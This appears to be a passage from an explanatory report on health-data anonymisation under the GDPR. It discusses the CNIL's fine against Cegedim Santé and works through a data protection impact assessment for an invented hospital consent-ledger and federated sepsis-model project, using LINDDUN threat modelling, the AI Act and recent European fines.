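| Exact visit dates | Not allowed | Allowed if the risk is low enough | Allowed if the risk is low enough |
| Lasting patient code | Allowed if not derived from patient information | Allowed if the risk is low enough | Usually makes records easier to isolate |
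| Main weakness | Ignores unusual combinations | Depends on the expert's judgement | Depends on assumptions about who knows what |

An American hospital could keep the codes in the table of five visits and still pass Safe Harbor if it replaced the dates with "2025". The table would fail No Record Isolation, however, because Patient A would remain the only woman with both asthma and depression. Under Safe Harbor, Cegedim Santé would have had to remove its exact consultation dates but could have kept the diagnoses, prescriptions and lasting codes. The company's outside evaluation resembled an Expert Determination because it assessed the chance that someone would obtain and misuse the data.

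Safe Harbor did well in one test for the US government. Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky (2011) tried to match 15,000 de-identified hospital records to a commercial database of named people. Only 216 records had a unique combination of demographic details. The researchers found 28 apparent matches, but only two were correct, which is 0.013% of all the records.

This is good evidence that removing dates and detailed postcodes defeats a simple comparison of demographic data. But the test did not use the patients' medical histories, which attackers have exploited elsewhere, and it came long before modern language models.

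### Does a strict test block useful research?

Cegedim Santé said the decision would penalise a public health programme run by volunteer doctors. Its managing director, Benoit Garibal, contested the fine in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Sanction de 800 000 euros décidée par la Cnil*. In its defence before the CNIL, the company argued that no useful dataset can have zero risk and that regulators should measure how likely identification really is. It noted that in December 2023 a judge in Milan had wanted an independent expert to measure this in a similar case against the group's Italian subsidiary.

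Researchers need to follow patients over time to discover a drug's late side effects. The lasting code that makes this possible also makes patients easier to isolate, but if strict rules prevent researchers from keeping it, some studies become impossible.

The CNIL replies that personal data can still be used for research. French law allowed the company to apply for authorisation, declare that it met a published standard or obtain patients' explicit consent. Other companies in the same market had applied for authorisation. If the data had counted as anonymous, Cegedim Santé could have sold or published them without telling patients or securing the files. It was reasonable to expect the company to apply for authorisation to use data this detailed.

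The company's complaint of uncertainty was stronger. The CNIL had inspected its predecessor in 2012 and closed the file in 2014 without demanding an authorisation, and it had published no standard of its own on anonymisation. The CNIL answered that the 2014 letter dated from before the GDPR, when "anonymity" meant only the absence of direct identifiers, and that European guidance was available. But that guidance gave no number that would tell a company in advance how much detail it had to remove. The EDPB's worked examples improve on this, but what counts as "insignificant" is still a matter of judgement.

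The company also compared its data with Open Damir, a public French database of health insurance payments that is more detailed in some respects. The CNIL replied that each row in Open Damir represents a reimbursement and that no code links a patient's rows over time. Hospitals could likewise publish data without lasting patient codes and handle linked histories under the GDPR.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

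The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would change what counts as personal data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the proposal's backers say the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029. The Commission wanted to write the SRB ruling into the GDPR's definition, but its text went further. Under that text, information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the people in it. The EDPB reads the ruling to mean that data can be personal for the holder too if it is likely to be passed to such a recipient.

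This would matter most to intermediaries that hold coded records and pass them on. It would probably not have helped Cegedim Santé, which had the means to identify patients itself.

The member states want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported after the announcement in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the EU's electronic privacy rules, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Parliament has no position yet, and nothing changes for hospitals until it agrees on a common text with the member states.

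## The European impact assessment, worked through for a hospital project

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a hospital to complete an impact assessment before it starts any project likely to put people at high risk. Under the older system, organisations notified the regulator in advance. Controllers now assess their own projects and must be able to show their reasoning (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*).

The GDPR does not prescribe a form for the assessment. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), adopted on 10 March 2026, is the first common European form. Hospitals do not have to use it, and those that do may still choose their own method of rating risks. Comments closed on 9 June, after which the national authorities are due to adopt the template as their only form or as a model for their own, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026).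 There appears to be no final version yet, so this example uses version 1.0.

In this invented project, two public hospitals and a private one plan a blockchain that records patients' consents to research. They also want to jointly train a model that warns ward staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hospital will train the model on the records of its own consenting patients, and a university will run the server that merges the weights.

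### Sections 0 to 2: the plan

Section 0 of the template identifies who is responsible and why they are doing an assessment. The three hospitals are joint controllers and the university is their processor. They need an assessment because Article 35 always requires one for large-scale processing of health data. European regulators also use a list of nine warning signs, two of which are usually enough to require an assessment. The project meets at least five: sensitive data, large scale, combined datasets, vulnerable people and new technology.

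Section 1 follows the data from collection to deletion. The hospitals draw six flows:

1. A patient's decision goes from a tablet to the hospital's consent database.
2. The hospital writes a commitment to that decision on the blockchain.
3. Consenting patients' records go to a training computer inside the hospital.
4. The hospital sends its new weights to the university.
5. The university returns the merged model.
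6. The model reads a current patient's results and alerts a nurse.

Section 2 requires a legal ground for each purpose, so the hospitals have to separate training from use on the ward, which the Royal Free did not do. They base ward use on the provision of care. For training, the public hospitals rely on a research task under national law, while the private one may have to rely on its legitimate interests and show that patients' interests do not outweigh them. The hospitals treat the consents as an additional safeguard rather than as the legal ground.

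The same section covers data quality, which is a problem here because patients who die of sepsis or remain confused cannot sign a consent form. A model trained only on consenting patients would therefore learn mostly from milder cases. The hospitals decide to compare the death rate in the training data with the rate among all their sepsis patients. If the gap is large, they will need another lawful way to include the sickest patients.

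For every safeguard, the hospitals tick "planned", "partially implemented" or "implemented". The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) reserves "implemented" for measures that work in the live system, with evidence. Hardly any measure can meet that standard before launch, so the hospitals should tick "planned" or "partially implemented" at first, attach results from a test system, and update the form once the project is running.

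### Section 3: finding the risks with LINDDUN

The template separates risks that exist even when everything works as intended from risks that arise through mistakes, failures and attacks. The distinction is useful because a list of possible security failures would have missed the problem at the Royal Free, where the transfer of 1.6 million records went exactly as agreed.

The template does not include a method for finding risks, so the hospitals use LINDDUN, a KU Leuven method for checking data flows. Mina Deng and colleagues published it in 2011 and named it after its seven types of threat. The team uses threat trees to break a broad threat down into specific causes, then chooses countermeasures and reviews its own work.

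| Threat | Meaning | Example in the hospital project |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data or actions to learn more about a person or group | Two entries minutes apart show that one patient joined two studies |
| Identifying | Finding out who somebody is | An attacker works out whose record influenced the model |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim or action to a person | A patient cannot deny having joined a study |
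| Detecting | Deducing from observation that a person is involved | An entry appears just after a clinic's only appointment |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing or sharing too much | The training data include psychiatric notes that the model does not need |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Leaving people uninformed or unable to act | A patient withdraws but stays in the training data |
| Non-compliance | Departing from the law, standards or good practice | No hospital has agreed to answer erasure requests |

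Six flows and seven threats give 42 questions, before counting the databases and computers that the flows connect. Most of the answers will be short, but working through every question helps the team consider the less obvious combinations. Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* observes that most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance.

LINDDUN has gaps that matter here. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) points out that LINDDUN does not fully cover the risks specific to generative AI, because its developers did not have such models in mind. The sepsis model is not generative, but it can also memorise patients' data, so the hospitals still need the attack tests described for medical imaging. In *Question 2*, the US standards agency NIST applied LINDDUN to genetic sequencing and added a second method to describe attacks,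 because LINDDUN identifies threats only in the abstract.

The Spanish authority, the AEPD, found that LINDDUN concentrates on technical threats and does not always match the GDPR's requirements. Its *An Introduction to LIINE4DU 1.0* (2024) proposes a variant with four more categories: inaccuracy, exclusion, data breach and deception. The variant drops non-compliance because unlawful processing should not go ahead at all. Inaccuracy matters for a sepsis model because a wrong blood result could cause a missed alert, even if nobody's privacy is harmed.

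### When proof becomes a threat

Security engineers usually want non-repudiation, which means that a hospital that signs an entry with its private key cannot later deny having made it. Blockchain suppliers advertise this as an advantage. LINDDUN lists the same property as a threat because it is written from the point of view of the person the data describes. *Integrating Usage Control into Distributed Ledger Technology for Internet of Things Privacy* (2023), a study of energy data on a distributed ledger, lists households' inability to deny having generated their data as a threat. *On the Privacy of Mental Health Apps* (2022) gives the example of companies whose stored records of users' actions cannot be deleted.

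Suppose somebody leaks a list of patients who joined a study of alcohol addiction. A patient on the list could tell an employer that it was forged. But if the leak also contains the random numbers behind the commitments, the employer can check each name against the blockchain and confirm that the list is genuine.

The patient may need that proof too, for example if a hospital claims consent that the patient never gave. The AEPD's variant therefore counts non-repudiation as a threat only when it affects the person's fundamental rights. A sensible aim for the consent ledger is to prevent hospitals from denying what they recorded and outsiders from proving what a patient decided. Signing with the hospitals' keys and using commitments achieves this for as long as the random numbers stay secret.

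### Is the project necessary, and does it need a blockchain?

Section 3 next covers whether the processing is effective and whether anything less intrusive would do. A widely used sepsis model from the American software company Epic performed poorly when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at a Michigan hospital in 2021. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. If the new model performed like that, the hospitals could hardly argue that they needed to use thousands of records. They therefore plan to run it for three months without alerting staff and compare it with the scoring chart that nurses already use.

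For a blockchain project, the EDPB says the assessment must also describe who governs the blockchain and what other activities share its infrastructure. The hospitals must look for data the blockchain produces as it runs, such as transactions waiting for a block, abandoned blocks, and records of which computers communicated. They must also include their answers to the EDPB's four questions about choosing a blockchain. The hardest one for this project is why nothing less intrusive would do.

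In their draft, the hospitals answer that an append-only log would need an operator, and that the private hospital will not accept a log run by its public competitors. That could be a good reason if they had evidence for it, such as a written refusal and a record of the other operators they had approached.

The last step is to assess proportionality, because even a necessary project can burden patients more than it benefits them. The hospitals expect earlier treatment for future patients, but the people whose records train the model may never benefit, so it is more important that they can leave the project easily.

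### Section 4: rating four risks

The hospitals rate likelihood from 1 (remote) to 4 (almost certain) and severity from 1 (a nuisance) to 4 (serious, lasting harm), then multiply the two. They treat 8 or more as high, 4 to 6 as medium and 3 or less as low. The initial rating accounts for the safeguards in their first plan.

| Risk | Initial rating | Additional measure | Evidence that it works | Remaining risk |
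|---|---|---|---|---|
| The time of an entry reveals that a patient consented | 3 × 3 = 9 | Each hospital writes one Merkle root a day, even if nobody has consented | A tester who knows the appointment times tries to guess who consented | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| A leaked file proves that a patient joined a study | 2 × 3 = 6 | Random numbers in a separate store, which two people must open together | Staff try to export names and random numbers from an ordinary account | 1 × 3 = 3 |
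| The model reveals a training patient's data | 2 × 4 = 8 | Secure aggregation, differential privacy, and no HIV or psychiatric data | An attack test on a model trained with planted fictitious patients | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| A withdrawal does not reach every copy or the model | 4 × 2 = 8 | A nightly update of the training list, and retraining every three months | Staff withdraw fictitious patients and search all three hospitals for them | 2 × 2 = 4 |

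**Timing.** In the test, 50 fictitious patients attend appointments, and a coin toss decides whether each one consents. When the hospital writes entries immediately, the tester correctly guesses whether the patient consented in 47 cases. When it writes one root a day, the tester gets 27 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about a third of the time. But the test is small. A tester who could guess correctly two times out of three would still get 27 or fewer right about one time in 25, so the hospitals plan to repeat the test with more patients.

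**Proof of consent.** The export attempt fails and the security team receives an alert. The hospitals also delete one fictitious patient's random number and confirm that an auditor can no longer verify that patient's consent. The remaining risk is that two employees with access could collude.

For the model, noise and secure aggregation reduce the likelihood to 1, so the product falls from 8 to 4, which is medium on the scale. But the EDPB warns that a very severe risk may be unacceptable even if it is unlikely. The product doesn't reflect this, because a remote chance of exposing an HIV diagnosis gets the same 4 as an almost certain nuisance. The hospitals therefore also remove HIV and psychiatric data from the training records, including any medicines that would reveal those conditions, which lowers the severity to 3. They then have to check that the model still detects sepsis about as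 well as before.

**Withdrawal.** In the first drill, a fictitious patient's data turns up in a backup that one hospital had forgotten. The hospital adds the backup to its deletion routine and repeats the drill successfully. If a patient withdraws the day after the model is retrained, their data still influences it for up to three months, and the hospitals must say so in the consent form.

A complete assessment would contain many more risks. The template requires at least those that could lead to unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes to it, and its loss. In this project, a criminal might steal a nurse's password, a hospital might backdate a consent, or ransomware might destroy the random numbers, making every commitment impossible to verify.

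### Sections 5 and 6: advice and decision

The hospitals must ask their data protection officers, who monitor compliance from inside the organisation, for advice and record what they did in response. They should also seek patients' views where appropriate, or explain why they did not. Former sepsis patients could tell them whether three months is an acceptable wait after a withdrawal.

One of the officers notices a contradiction in the draft. The hospitals say they cannot agree on who should run a consent log, yet they have agreed that the university will run the training server. The university could run the log as well, and each hospital could keep a copy of the log's daily root.

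Section 6 lists four possible decisions: abandon the project, consult the authority, proceed, or proceed on conditions. The hospitals choose the last and set two conditions. They will replace the blockchain with an append-only log at the university unless they can document why that would not work, and every hospital must pass the withdrawal drill before launch. With the log, the risks from running blockchain nodes would disappear, but the four ratings would still apply because a log of commitments has the same problems with timing and proof.

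### Who checks the result

The hospitals have so far assessed themselves. Several outside or semi-independent checks exist, but few of them involve a test of the running system.

| Check | What the reviewer examines | Does anybody examine the running system? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | The assessment, and how the hospital carries it out | The officer may, but the GDPR requires no particular test |
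| Prior consultation (Article 36) | The assessment and supporting documents | Usually not, because processing has not started |
| Europrivacy certification (Article 42) | Documents and actual practice, against approved criteria | Yes, in samples and at intervals |
| ISO 31700-1 | Nothing, unless the hospital hires an assessor | Only if the hospital arranges it |

The data protection officer is closest to the system. The GDPR gives officers access to the data and the processing, and forbids the hospital from telling them how to do their work or dismissing them for doing it. But officers are often hospital employees, and the hospital may overrule their advice if it records the decision.

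The hospitals must consult the authority before processing starts if a high risk remains after all the planned measures. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more for complex cases. It can also use its general powers to investigate or prohibit the processing. But the hospitals rate the risk themselves, so a hospital that underestimates it can conclude that it need not consult. In the example, no remaining risk scores above 4, so the authority would see the assessment only if it asked.

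Certification under Article 42 is voluntary and lasts up to three years. An accredited body or the authority checks particular processing operations against approved criteria. In October 2022 the EDPB approved the criteria of Europrivacy as the first European Data Protection Seal, which is valid throughout the EU. A certificate can help a hospital demonstrate compliance but does not reduce its responsibility. An auditor who samples deletion requests could find a forgotten backup but still miss a more important one.

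ISO 31700-1, published in 2023, sets out 30 high-level requirements for privacy by design in consumer goods and services. They cover a product's whole life, including what happens to a customer's data when they stop using the product. The standard suits a patient app better than a consent database shared by hospitals. ISO does not inspect organisations for compliance, and following the standard does not amount to certification under Article 42.

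### Two Italian fines under Article 25

Regulators often look more closely at the technology when they investigate an incident or carry out an inspection. In April 2022 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the Perugia hospital trust €40,000 for breaches that included Article 25. Hospital staff could report wrongdoing through a web application, but inspectors found that they reached it through systems that recorded their browsing. The logs could therefore reveal who had used it, including possible whistleblowers. The hospital had also not carried out an impact assessment. The Garante fined its software supplier, ISWEB, another €40,000.

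In September 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined a local health authority near Naples, ASL Napoli 3 Sud, €30,000 after a ransomware attack that affected the data of 842,000 patients and employees. Staff could log in remotely with only a username and password, and the network had no internal barriers to stop the malware from spreading. The Garante treated these weaknesses as failures of both security and data protection by design.

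In both cases, the authority's findings concerned how real systems were configured. The fines were far below the €10 million maximum, and the Naples fine came after patients had been harmed. Regulators have imposed many other penalties on hospitals for similar faults under Article 32, the GDPR's security article, so counting only Article 25 fines understates how often they punish poor design.

### What the AI Act adds

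The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on high-risk systems. The sepsis model could count as high-risk in two ways, and lawmakers have postponed the duties to a different date for each.

| Why the model is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| The emergency department uses it to decide which patients to see first | 2 December 2027 |
| It is a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor | 2 August 2028 |

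The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality and representativeness of the training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and test accuracy and cybersecurity. The hospitals would probably share these duties for the sepsis model, because they are developing it under their own names. As users, they must also assign trained staff to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. The logs contain patient data, so the impact assessment needs to include a date for deleting them.

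EU medical device law lets a hospital build software for its own use without an outside assessor, under strict conditions. One condition is that the hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity, which makes the exemption hard to use for a model that three hospitals share. If an assessor examines the model, the AI Act allows the assessor to access the training data and, where necessary, to run further tests. With federated learning, those data are held at three hospitals, and giving the assessor access is a disclosure that the hospitals have to plan for.

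Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems, including those for emergency triage. This assessment covers matters such as discrimination and access to care, and can build on an existing data protection assessment. The European Commission is preparing a questionnaire for it, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority has released free software that scores the risk to each right. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two assessments in one 64-page form.

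These dates may not be final for hospitals. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties would no longer apply directly.

### Does self-assessment become paperwork?

One objection to a 64-page form is that staff will concentrate on filling it in. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Ari Waldman drew on interviews with privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers to argue that companies and their compliance suppliers often replace legal duties with checklists and documents that merely look like compliance.

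The quality of an assessment also depends on who writes it. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US government departments that were introducing radio chips in travel documents in the 2000s. Both had the same legal duty to assess privacy, but the State Department's assessment was cursory, while the Department of Homeland Security's was much more thorough. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed the difference largely to the expertise and standing of Homeland Security's privacy office. For a hospital, it is therefore a warning sign if the data protection officer first sees the form when it is ready for the director to sign.

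A Spanish case from outside health care shows what a poor assessment looks like. FC Barcelona used face and voice recognition to update its membership records, according to datenschutz notizen. The club's assessment rated 14 of 17 risks as low and the other three as negligible, the news site PPC Land reported. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the club €500,000. VinciWorks' *GDPR lessons from the €500k fine against FC Barcelona* describes the club's reasoning as circular, because it assumed that biometric checks were justified and did not properly analyse alternatives such as checking documents by hand. The hospitals' first draft answer about the blockchain had much the same fault.

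The airport operator Aena received a larger fine, €10,043,002, for its facial recognition system. Its assessment did not show that the system was necessary and proportionate, according to the law firm CMS, and the AEPD suspended the processing until Aena produced a proper assessment. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* reports that the company is appealing.

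These decisions show that regulators read assessments and reject bad ones. They are weak evidence of how common bad ones are, because authorities tend to investigate projects that have already attracted complaints, and most organisations never publish their assessments. Measurement is also a problem in research on health data. *Bad Diagnosis* (2026), a study of consent and data collection in medical apps, used LINDDUN but found that not all seven of its categories are relevant or measurable at scale.

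The law firm Reed Smith thinks a single template will improve the weakest assessments, and it welcomes the separation of design risks from operational ones. PPC Land reported that some privacy professionals also welcomed the template, while others called the wait of almost eight years "mind boggling". According to the law firm Matheson, the Digital Omnibus would require a common template, so this one may become compulsory.

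The template is an improvement because it includes a request for evidence beside each safeguard. But under both the template and the EDPB's guidelines on Article 25, a hospital can still offer an argument instead of measurements, and nobody outside the hospital has to check it. Publishing the test results, without details that would help an attacker, would make it harder to substitute an unchecked argument for measurements. The template includes a question about whether the hospital intends to publish its assessment, but the hospital can answer "no".
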